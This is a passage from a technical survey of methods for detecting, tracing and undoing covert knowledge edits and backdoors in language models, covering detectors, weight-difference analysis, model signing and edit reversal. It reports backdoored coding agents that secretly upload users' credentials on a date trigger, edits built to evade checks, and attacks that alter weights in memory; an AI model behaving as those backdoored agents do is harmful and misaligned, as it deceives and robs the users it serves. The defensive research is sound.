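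Much of that score may come from reading the answer rather than detecting the edit. One classifier received only text, with no probabilities or internal vectors. On models edited with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, it scored between 0.75 and 0.82, while the best classifier of any kind scored between 0.82 and 0.86. A classifier can recognise an insult, and so get the type right, without any evidence that someone changed the weights. Li and colleagues also found that their classifiers didn't make full use of the available signals to separate edited from unedited knowledge, the distinction that matters most here.

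The FT-M experiments are still useful because DEED's tests did not cover fine-tuning. They also suggest that DEED could improve with a different classifier. AdaBoost was the weakest of the eight classifiers on all four FT-M models, and logistic regression beat it by 12 to 27 points.

### The same words in different tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a text into tokens in one fixed way. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "The novel 1984 was written by" into "The", " novel", " ", "198", "4" and so on. But anyone running an open model can feed it tokens directly and split the same text differently, for example starting with "T", "h", "e", " ", "n", "ove", "l". Training doesn't include such splits, but models can often process them correctly anyway.

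Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make Llama 3 name George R.R. Martin as the author of *1984*. The edited model named Martin with the usual tokenization. With one that began letter by letter, it named George Orwell, the original answer, and with a third it named Michael Moorcock.

ROME's formula explains why this can happen. It fits the update to the subject's usual key k, and for any other key x the shift in the output is the intended shift multiplied by

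kᵀC⁻¹x / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This ratio is 1 for k itself. An unusual split of the same name produces a somewhat different key. If its ratio is 0.3, the value moves only 30% of the way to the new one, which may be too little to displace the old answer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also compute their updates for particular keys, so the same reasoning applies to them. If the split is too unusual, though, the model no longer recognises the subject and gives a random answer.

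Baser and colleagues tried 30 random splits of each prompt on five models, six editing or unlearning methods and six datasets. On average, the models gave the old answer on 38.6% of the splits. This understates how often edits fail, because even an unedited model answers some splits wrongly. In one test, Llama 3 gave the right answer on 70.1% of splits before editing and still gave it on 43.8% after a MEMIT edit.

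Their detector, Toketive, looks for splits that are unusual enough to miss the edit but still make sense to the model:

1. Run the prompt normally. Record the answer and the vector at the end of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the model.
2. Try other splits, and keep 20 whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 with the normal one.
3. If fewer than 10% of these splits give the normal answer, label the fact as edited.
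4. To recover the old answer, collect 50 splits with a similarity of at least 0.7, discard those that still give the normal answer and take the most common answer among the rest.

Toketive needs no training and no other model. Baser and colleagues chose the 10% threshold on one combination of model, method and dataset, then used it unchanged for the other 179. Average F1 was 84.2%. The old answer was the most common answer 60.9% of the time and in the top five 74.5% of the time.

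Toketive's detection score is reported as a 26% improvement on the best alternative, which scored 66.7%. A detector would also score 66.7% on a half-edited test set by calling every fact edited, so the improvement is weak evidence that Toketive detects edits well. The false-alarm rate is more informative. Over the 30 pairs of model and dataset, Toketive wrongly flagged about 12% of unedited facts on average, and up to 17%.

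In practice the rate could well be higher, because the tests used only facts that the original model answered correctly. If a model barely knows a fact, an odd split may change its answer even when no one has edited the model.

Baser and colleagues exclude fine-tuned changes from the method's scope, and a side experiment suggests it would find fewer of them. They also found that an edit designed to evade the check can largely do so, but it disturbs many more neighbouring facts. None of the six editing methods was meta-learned, so Toketive's results don't fill the gap that DEED left with MEND and MALMEN. Neither detector was tested on the deepest false facts, which Slocum and colleagues implanted by fine-tuning on thousands of documents.

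Changing the prompt can also bring old answers back. MEMENTO, the method in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), recovered 80% of held-out edited facts across three models and five editing methods. A version that used only readable text recovered 49%. But MEMENTO also improved recall in unedited models, by 54% relative to ordinary prompting. A different answer under such a prompt is therefore a reason to check for an edit, but the model may just have had trouble recalling the fact.

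### Reading the new answer from the weights

DEED, KETI and Toketive all need a question about the edited fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced EditScope, which needs only the edited matrix and is meant to output the new object. For the Liberty Island edit, it should output "Scotland" without a prompt that mentions the island.

EditScope does this by retraining part of the model to treat the matrix as its input. The ordinary input is always the same five meaningless tokens. During training, Youssef and colleagues inserted one edited matrix after another and adjusted other weights until the model produced each edit's new object. The training set had 600 matrices, each with one edited fact, covering 20 relations such as a person's native language. They tested EditScope on new matrices, some with edits to relations absent from the training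 set.

| Share of edits for which EditScope named the new object | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
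| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

DEED did worst on MEND edits, which are among the easiest for EditScope. EditScope fails almost completely on AlphaEdit edits. Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit's restrictions on the update leave the new object less prominent in the weights. Toketive doesn't depend on that prominence. A checker who doesn't know the editing method would therefore do well to try more than one detector.

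Youssef and colleagues assume that the checker has no access to the original weights. EditScope can be applied to a suspect matrix without them, but it was trained with them. Each of the 600 training matrices was the original matrix plus one known edit, and so was each test matrix. A checker who can make such a training set already has the original and could subtract it from the suspect matrix. A checker without the original would have to add practice edits to the suspect matrix, so each training example would contain the unknown edit as well as a known one. That would be a fairer test of the method, and its results might be worse.

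Recovering the object also gives only one part of the triple, leaving the subject and relation to be found. To guess the relation, Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier on compressed versions of the edited matrices. With two possible relations, it was right 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. With 30 possible relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with under 4% for random guessing. The subject remains unknown, but a checker who has the word "Scotland" can ask the model about many places and look for ones it wrongly puts there.

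The checker must first know which matrix to examine. In some models, a ROME edit makes the rows of the edited matrix more similar to one another. Its rank-one update adds a multiple of the same vector to every row, so if most of the multiples have the same sign, most of the rows shift in the same direction. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8.

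In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018 after a single edit, and the edited matrix stood out from the unedited matrices of every layer. The rise was smaller in GPT-J and not significant in Llama 3, because about half of Llama 3's rows moved one way and half the other. Removing a matrix's largest singular directions also changes the model's output more if the matrix has been edited. Over a range of such removals, GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of the same text if it was edited and 1.37 if it wasn't. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36.

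### Ten edits among 100,000 facts

Most of these detectors are tested on sets in which about half the facts are edited. Edited facts would be rare in a real model, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Suppose a checker has a list of 100,000 facts, and someone has edited 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of edited facts and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 9 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. On a test set where half the facts were edited, the same detector would have an F1 of 92%.

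The checker can't even tell from the number of alarms that the model has been tampered with. A clean model would produce 5,000 alarms on average, and the count would typically vary by about 70 in either direction by chance, so nine extra alarms would be too few to notice.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about one unedited fact in 11,000. No published result comes close to showing such a low rate. If the test set was balanced, DEED's best score, for ROME edits to GPT-J, implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, or 1,400 false alarms per 100,000 unedited facts. Toketive's average false-alarm rate of 12% would give 12,000.

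The detector with the higher F1 may even be the wrong one for this job. Baser and colleagues compared Toketive with a cruder version that used random splits instead of trying to pick promising ones. On one dataset of well-known facts, the cruder version caught only 30% to 65% of the edits, depending on the model, but raised no false alarms on any of the five models. Toketive caught 82% to 93% and wrongly flagged 7% to 16% of the unedited facts. Someone searching a long list might prefer the cruder version, although its false-alarm rate varied on other datasets and reached 27% on one.

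Running a second detector on the flagged facts would help if its errors were independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave 8 true alarms and about 250 false ones. But the errors are probably related, since a fact that the model has learned only weakly could cause errors in both detectors.

Even the first detector is useful, because it cuts the facts to look up from 100,000 to about 5,000 and misses only one of the ten edits. It's more practical when the checker already suspects a topic. In a list of 200 facts about drugs with one edited, it would raise about 10 false alarms and probably catch the edit, and a pharmacist could check the flagged answers in an afternoon.

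Methods that read the weights partly avoid the problem because they have far fewer things to test. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a test that wrongly flagged 5% of their feed-forward matrices would raise one or two false alarms. EditScope isn't such a test yet, because it was trained only on edited matrices and would presumably name an object for a clean one too.

### What each check requires

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Preparation | Needs a list of suspect facts |
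|---|---|---|---|
| DEED | Output probabilities, and internal vectors if available | Known edits in the suspect or a related model | Yes |
| KETI classifiers | Internal vectors, or answers with their log-probabilities | Known edits of each type | Yes |
| Toketive | Internal vectors and control over the tokens | None, once the threshold is set | Yes |
| EditScope | Weights | 600 matrices with known edits | No |
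| Similarity between rows | Weights | None | No |

A customer with only a chat window can't run most of these checks. Some hosted services report the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* suggests estimating the rest by asking the same question many times. Estimating 1,000 probabilities per fact this way would take a very large number of questions. The customer can't use Toketive because a hosted service does its own tokenizing.

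None of these studies tested an edited retriever, and most of the methods would need changes to work on one. DEED uses next-token probabilities, which a retriever doesn't have, and EditScope identifies an edit's new object, which a retriever also lacks. Toketive's idea might be easier to adapt, by splitting a query in unusual ways and checking whether the same passages still come first. CareAttack computes its edit from the target queries as the retriever normally reads them, so an unusual split might well not trigger the edit, but nobody seems to have tried this.

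## Checking a model against its original

Finding an edit is much easier with a trusted copy of the model from before the edit. Subtracting the two sets of weights gives zero wherever nothing has changed. If a ROME edit is the only change to Llama 3 8B, the difference is zero in every matrix but one, and a checker can find that matrix without a list of suspect facts or a trained classifier. A checker who has only a short record of the original, such as a cryptographic hash, can still tell whether the file has changed, but not how.

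### Hashes and signatures

The usual record is a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing a single weight produces an unrelated fingerprint, and the chance that two different files share one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. An identical file always matches, so this check avoids the thousands of false alarms that a search through 100,000 facts would raise. It also works on retrievers, where detectors that don't need an original are untested.

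An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it too. To solve this problem, the publisher lists the hashes of all its files in a manifest and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) describes model signing in NGC, the company's catalogue. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, promotes signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users.

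Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance of October 2026 puts this check before any testing. As Help Net Security quotes it, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." This advice is especially sound for edits, which general benchmarks usually miss. Under the guidance, companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. The two companies' later work is mostly about behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a free suite of evaluations and corrective training that NVIDIA released in December 2026.

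These documents are voluntary industry guidance. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe two formats for recording a model's history, which are also voluntary. One is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the other is CycloneDX ML-BOM, which lists a model's components. Sun and colleagues want policymakers to consider making "edit auditability" a standard compliance requirement.

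A signature check has to cover every weight that affects the answers. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's memory components with a signed manifest before the model loads. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the copy with their backdoor. A check of the memory table alone would have missed that backdoor. If a developer distributes the table separately, the signature also has to link the table to its model.

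No check of this kind detects a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. If an employee edits a model before it is signed, the edited model will have a valid signature. The publisher can make this harder by recording hashes at each stage of development and storing them where the people who can change the weights can't alter them. Customers still have to trust the publisher to do this.

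### Reading the edit from the weight difference

A failed hash check shows only that the file differs from the original, and people modify open models for many legitimate reasons. Sun and colleagues developed KSTER, a method that uses the difference between the two models' weights to work out what an edit was about.

A checker can first use the difference between the original and edited weight matrices to estimate the number of edits. The rank of the difference, the number of independent directions among its rows, is one for a ROME edit and normally N for a batch of N edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. If a developer announces that an update corrects 50 names and the difference has rank 51, the update probably includes a change the developer didn't announce. In practice, rounding when the editor saves the file puts a small error in every weight, so the checker would have to count only the directions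 that clearly stand out from that error.

The rows also indicate which subjects were edited. In ROME's update, every row is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, where k is the subject's key and C summarises the keys to protect, so multiplying the difference by C turns each row into a multiple of kᵀ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, k was (1, 1), C had the entries 9 and 1, and the second row of the update was (0.2, 1.8). This row points almost straight along (0, 1), so a checker who used it directly would suspect the wrong subject. Multiplying it by C gives (1.8, 1.8), which points along (1, 1). Multiplying MEMIT's row by C gives the same direction.

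The checker then looks for names whose keys fit:

1. Multiply the difference by C and find its N main directions.
2. Put each name on a long list into a stock sentence, such as one about a person's mother tongue, run it through the original model and record the key.
3. Work out how much of each key lies within the N directions. For a single edit, this is the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the name's key and the recovered one.
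4. Pick the N names with the highest scores.

One stock sentence is enough because the key depends mostly on the subject and very little on the words around it. For AlphaEdit, the checker also has to apply the method's projection to the candidate keys, because that projection removes part of every key.

Sun and colleagues hid 100 edited subjects in a list of about 2,000. For comparison, they tried to find the edited subjects from the models' outputs alone, by picking the names for which the next-token probabilities had changed most.

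| Share of 100 edited subjects found, CounterFact | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 68% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 59% | 95% | 51% |

AlphaEdit, which evaded EditScope almost completely, gives no protection here. KSTER also found the subject of every ROME edit, although the test covered only 30 edits (five runs for each combination of three models and two datasets). Comparing outputs missed only one of the 30. A customer who can query both the old and new versions of a hosted model and see the probabilities might therefore catch a single edit without having the weights. But an ordinary update changes far more than one fact, and the other changes would probably hide the edit.

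Extending the list to 10 million names lowered performance by at most three percentage points. The added names came from IMDb, a film database, so many may have been easy to tell apart from CounterFact's companies and places. The checker doesn't need the editor's own copy of C, because an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well for MEMIT as one from 100,000.

KSTER finds the relation by putting the recovered name into 1,000 sentence templates and measuring the uncertainty of the original and edited models' next-token predictions. Editing makes the model give its new answer a very high probability, so KSTER ranks the templates by the drop in uncertainty divided by the uncertainty left after editing. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the right template ranked first for 51% of the CounterFact edits and in the top 20 for 94%. On zsRE, the figures were 33% and 76%.

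The ranking can help an auditor even when the right template isn't at the top. For an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the right template ranked 17th, but the templates above it included others about location, such as where the band's headquarters are. An auditor who asked both models a few questions about the band and places would soon notice that they disagreed. The method does worse when an edit makes the model less certain, and the right template can then fall almost to the bottom of the list.

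Sun and colleagues present their result mainly as a privacy leak. If a company edits Alice's phone number out of an open model and publishes the new version, anyone who kept the old version can recover Alice's name from the difference between the two and then ask the old model for the number. In their full test on Llama 3, the attack's first guess at the original answer was right for 32% of CounterFact edits, and the answer was among the top 20 guesses for 74%. They also see the method as an audit tool that a regulator could use to check that an update contains only the corrections its developer claims. The two uses are hard to separate, because a method that lets an auditor read an edit also lets everyone else read it.

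They also found that an editor can disguise which subjects an update concerns. A checker would still see that the weights differ from the original, but a list of subjects that looks harmless doesn't prove the update was harmless.

KSTER requires both sets of weights, the editing method with its settings, and a list that includes the right name. If the name is missing, the checker gets the nearest wrong ones. Sun and colleagues tested only ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but the same reasoning should apply to CareAttack's edits to retrievers. The least-squares formula that CareAttack shares with MALMEN can also be written as

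S = D(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹Uᵀ

so its rows are combinations of the target keys, and the checker wouldn't even need C. Someone with the original retriever could score a list of likely queries, such as product searches, and see which ones the edit was for. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### When training has changed every weight

Fine-tuning rarely leaves such a simple pattern. The usual optimizers rescale each weight's step separately, so the weight difference loses the gradient's low-rank form. LoRA produces a low-rank difference, but its user chooses the rank in advance, so the rank doesn't measure anything about the training.

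In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the two models' internal vectors instead of their weights. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training topic and averaged the difference between their middle-layer vectors at each of the first five token positions. If fine-tuning changed only what the model does on the training topic, these averages should carry no information about the topic.

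The vector difference between a model and its original carried a lot of information, which could be read in two ways. Patchscope, an existing tool, inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model turn it into a word. Steering adds the vector to the model's own vectors while it writes. One small Gemma model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Patchscope gave words such as "Culinary". When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake baking method.

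The test covered 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, the method Slocum and colleagues used for their deep implants. Others had learned to give dangerous advice, to express a love of cats or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. Minder and colleagues gave the readings to GPT-5, which could also ask the original and the fine-tuned model five questions. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. Without the readings, it identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 questions.

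For the false facts, a correct answer at this level meant naming the topic, such as cake baking, not the false claim. GPT-5 gave a detailed and largely correct description for only 30% of the models (1% without the readings). Knowing the topic is still very useful to a checker, who can then search a few hundred facts instead of everything the model knows.

The comparison doesn't require the exact model that the edit started from. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues used the base model from before chat training instead, and GPT-5 did about as well. A checker may first have to find out which original to use. Cisco could detect links between models and their sources even after further training and release under another publisher's name.

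Minder and colleagues regard the trace as a form of overfitting. Since every training text shares one topic, the model can lower its loss by favouring that topic on every input. The trace mostly disappears when the training data is more varied, and broad chat training leaves little or none, so for an auditor, finding no trace is weak evidence that a model hasn't been tampered with. They also conclude that it may be unrealistically easy for researchers to tell what narrowly trained test models were trained on. KSTER is the better tool for edits like ROME's, which they didn't test. Those edits are supposed to leave the model's behaviour on unrelated text unchanged, so they would probably shift the average very little.

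A cruder idea is to measure how far a model's weights have moved and distrust the model if they have moved a long way. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* on two Qwen3 models they had fine-tuned as programming agents. When the date in the system prompt was in 2026, the agents also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server, without mentioning it in their replies. For comparison, the researchers trained harmless agents with the same settings on the same conversations, without the poisoned copies.

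The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures movement by comparing how the values in a matrix are distributed before and after training. If 30% of the weights were below some value before training and 34% are below it after, the statistic is at least 0.04. Each model's score is the largest statistic for any of its matrices.

| Largest shift from the base model | Harmless fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
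|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both sizes, the poisoned model moved further from its original than the harmless model did, and the gap remained when the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps. But the harmless 8B model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no fixed threshold could separate harmless models from poisoned ones. A score is informative only when compared with that of a harmless model with the same training.

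A checker therefore has to train that harmless model, which requires the suspect's training recipe. The publisher may have misdescribed the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how closely the checker has to match it. They also appear to have trained only one harmless model of each size, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is chance. Comparing internal vectors helped less, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.20.

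The size of the weight change is even less informative for edits to single facts. A ROME edit that corrects a chief executive's name changes the same matrix, in the same way and by roughly the same amount, as one that inserts a false name, so only someone who knows the right name can tell them apart.

### Compressed copies

Many people who run models at home download a smaller copy instead of the file that the developer signed. The copy is often in the GGUF format and stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Its hash differs from the original's whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, and Pallakonda and colleagues single out this step as a place where a backdoor would reach many users.

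The maker's signature on a compressed copy would show only who made it. To verify that the copy comes from the signed original, a checker has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found none that recorded enough information to do this. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none of the 198 had a full record of the software build that did the compression, and the GGUF format has no field for one.

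Two honest people with different computers can make different compressed files from the same original, because builds of the compression program can round differently. Compression groups the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number times the block's scale, so with a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.31 is stored as 3. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some builds round once and others round twice. This changes the last digits of the result, which occasionally makes the search choose a different scale and so changes the stored numbers.

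The gap looks fixable if makers publish more detail about how they produced their files. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories, but the published information was enough for only one. After they added the rounding setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 computer. Switching to the setting that gives the same result on both types of computer they tested raised perplexity by 0.06%. They couldn't reproduce the calibration data, even from the same text, so the maker has to publish that file along with its hash.

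They also tried a statistical comparison that tolerates legitimate differences between files, but it can miss small or well-aimed tampering. Even an exact match confirms only that the compression was faithful to its source. Users who are worried about this can more simply download the signed original and compress it themselves. The llama.cpp program that makes these files runs the compression on an ordinary processor, so users need enough disk space and time, but not a GPU.

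### Weights in a running computer

A hash check before loading covers the file on disk, but the model runs from a copy in the computer's memory. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change that copy while the model was running. According to the CNN report carried by Scripps News, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another test its response to a user with chest pain was to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and the file on disk would presumably still have passed the hash check.

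The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches either the server's remote-management computer or a data processing unit, a chip that helps run data centres, and the operator must have left certain protections off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Two outside hardware experts found the work credible. An intruder with this much access could do plenty of other damage, so the attack makes most sense for a state or a well-funded group that wants a particular system to give specific wrong answers.

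Rowhammer attacks alter memory by accessing it so intensively that neighbouring bits flip. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack that flips a single bit in the exponent of a model's weight. The exponent sets a number's scale, so in a common 16-bit format, flipping its top bit makes the weight about 65,000 times larger or smaller. A change that large is better suited to wrecking a model than to changing one fact.

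Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory as a defence, but TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that a newer attack from the Toronto group defeats it on four workstation cards and can give the attacker full control of the host computer. The attacker could then rewrite weights deliberately or tamper with the software that checks them. The attack is noticeable, however, because on one card with error correction on, it forced a reset about every two hours, which stopped every program running on the GPU.

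An operator could hash the weights in memory at regular intervals, but a compromised computer might report whatever hash the attacker likes. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a measurement of what is running. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind from the company OPAQUE, in which a model's weights stay encrypted until the chip has proved that the software matches conditions the developer signed. The company designed it to protect developers from their customers, but a customer could in principle use the same sort of proof to confirm which model a provider is running. The public demonstration tests only the logic of the scheme, with made-up evidence in place of real hardware. Physical attacks on such chips also exist, and an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce signatures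 that look just like genuine ones.

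## Undoing an edit

Undoing an edit takes two things. The model has to stop giving the new answer, and it has to give its old answer again. The first can happen without the second. In one test by Youssef and colleagues, an edit made GPT-2 XL place a road called National Highway 45 in Venezuela, where the original model had said Georgia. After they reversed the edit, the model said Mexico. The new answer was gone, but the old one hadn't come back. (Reversal aims for whatever the original model said, even if that was wrong.)

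### Restoring a saved copy

Anyone with a trusted copy of the original model can load it, which achieves both aims. This doesn't help if the provider edited the model before releasing it, or if nobody knows which model a suspicious file came from. Restoring the copy may also erase changes the owner wants to keep, such as a thousand legitimate corrections or months of further training. Even then, the owner can query the copy to find the old answer.

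Developers can prepare to undo their own edits by saving each one, though an attacker is unlikely to leave such a record. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that saves edits and removes the earlier edit of a fact before writing a new one. A saved edit takes little space. A ROME edit to Llama 3 8B consists of two vectors with about 18,000 numbers in total, while the matrix it changes has 59 million. Subtracting a saved edit restores the matrix exactly if no other edits followed it. Otherwise, the subtraction also shifts the values of any later subjects whose keys overlap with those of the removed edit.

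### Editing the fact back

Someone who knows the old answer can restore it with a second edit. This works better the more closely the second edit mirrors the first. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME changed the identity matrix into one with rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 2.8), so that the key (1, 1) returned (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). A second ROME edit with the same C and the old value as its target subtracts exactly what the first one added.

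With a plain gradient step instead, the target key (1, 1) again returns (1, 1), but the second row becomes (−0.8, 1.8) rather than the original (0, 1). The neighbouring key (1, 0) now returns (1, −0.8), which is further from the correct (1, 0) than the edited matrix's (1, 0.2).

Researchers test for this kind of leftover damage with a round edit, which changes a fact and then changes it back. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the test, and *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) describes scoring it by comparing the probabilities of all the correct answers before and after. This matters for questions with several correct answers, because a model can return to its old top answer and still have lost some of the others. The 2023 study found that most editing methods harmed the correct answers that the edit hadn't targeted.

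Repeated edits to one fact also seem to make it less stable. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) used AlphaEdit to insert a fact, replace it and insert it again. The third round worked less well than the first. This is only indirect evidence about reversal, because the third round restored an inserted fact, not one from the model's original training.

### Dropping the strongest directions

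Youssef and colleagues developed a method that needs neither the original model nor any information about the edited fact. It relies on singular value decomposition, a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

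ROME makes its new answer much more likely than necessary, so its update should be prominent among the largest terms. In GPT-2 XL, the update nearly coincides with the first term, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.77 in GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, no single term has a similarity above 0.37, which suggests that the edit is spread over several. The method therefore deletes the first k terms and keeps the rest, without any training.

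The two-dimensional example shows what this costs. Both singular values of the original matrix are 1, and those of the edited matrix are about 2.81 and 1.00. Deleting the first term has these effects:

| Key | Original output | Edited output | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (0.91, −0.03) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (0.99, −0.03) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (−0.08, 0.00) |

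Deleting the term removed the edit, but the second entry for the edited subject fell to about 0 instead of returning to 1. The deleted term also contained half of this tiny matrix, so the key (0, 1) now produces almost no output. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 terms, so deleting 11 removes less than 1% of them, although the largest terms matter more than the others.

Youssef and colleagues tried the method on 310 ROME edits per model. The table gives the best result for each.

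| Model | Terms deleted | Old answer back | New answer still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing an edit is easier than recovering the original answer because removal only requires the edit's strong signal to disappear. For recovery, the remaining terms must still produce the original answer, and the deleted terms may have contributed to it. In GPT-J, about 18% of the facts ended up with neither the edited answer nor the original.

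The recovery figures are also somewhat inflated, because they compare only the next token. In a later test, the original Llama 3 continued the prompt "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70", and the repaired model continued it with "the age of 88". This counts as a success because both continuations begin with "the".

The choice of k, the number of terms deleted, hardly matters for ROME. Youssef and colleagues picked the best value after seeing the results, but deleting 15 terms from any of the four models gives a score within about 1.3 percentage points of that model's best. On six general language tests, Llama 3 did about as well after this deletion as it had with the edit in place.

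The earlier check for edited matrices uses the same deletions and counts how many different continuations a model produces. Its published figures are averages over many edits, so someone checking a single suspect matrix would still need a threshold.

### Other editors and larger batches

The right number of terms depends heavily on how the attacker made the edit. These are the best recovery rates for other editing methods:

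| Editor and model | Single edit | Terms deleted | Batch of 1,000 edits | Terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74% | 1 | Not tested | |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% | 1 | Not tested | |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% | 54 | 67% | 490 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 33 | 47% | 1,065 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% | 475 | 81% | 550 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% | 2,162 | 63% | 1,065 |

Deleting the wrong number of terms can sharply reduce recovery. When Youssef and colleagues deleted two terms instead of one from GPT-J's MEND-edited matrices, recovery fell from 71% to 11%. At the other extreme, 2,162 terms is more than half the terms in each matrix that AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3. The general language tests covered only ROME edits with 15 terms deleted, so it's unclear how much general ability would survive such a large deletion. Zhang and colleagues found that general abilities depend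 heavily on the dominant directions, which is a reason to worry about deleting so many terms.

Holmov and colleagues instead trained a single mask that sets selected weights of the edited matrix to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 new ones. For ROME, the mask restored the original model's top prediction for 77% of the new edits in GPT-2 XL, 72% in Llama 3.2 3B and 66% in Qwen2.5 7B, while zeroing 10% to 15% of the matrix. Applying the mask before an edit also cut the edit's success rate from 98% to 38%. Training the mask requires the original model, but using it doesn't, so a developer could in principle publish one with each release.

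### Reversing only the harmful edits

Deleting whole terms removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to remove only chosen edits. Their method works inside the largest terms:

1. Split the edited matrix into its largest terms (256 for GPT-2 XL, 512 for bigger models) and the rest, which stays unchanged.
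2. Give every entry of the vectors u and v in the large terms a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it.
3. Build a rough stand-in for the original model by deleting all the large terms.
4. Adjust the gates by gradient descent until the model's predictions for the chosen facts resemble the stand-in's. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last one of the subject's name.
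5. Rescale the vectors to their old lengths and put the matrix back together.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and then reversed 50 of them at once. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit the same 50 facts back towards the stand-in's predictions. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of the 50 reversed facts on which the model again agreed with the original model. The second is the share of the other 50 facts on which it still agreed with the edited model.

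| Model and editor | CounterFact, gates | CounterFact, editing again | zsRE, gates | zsRE, editing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
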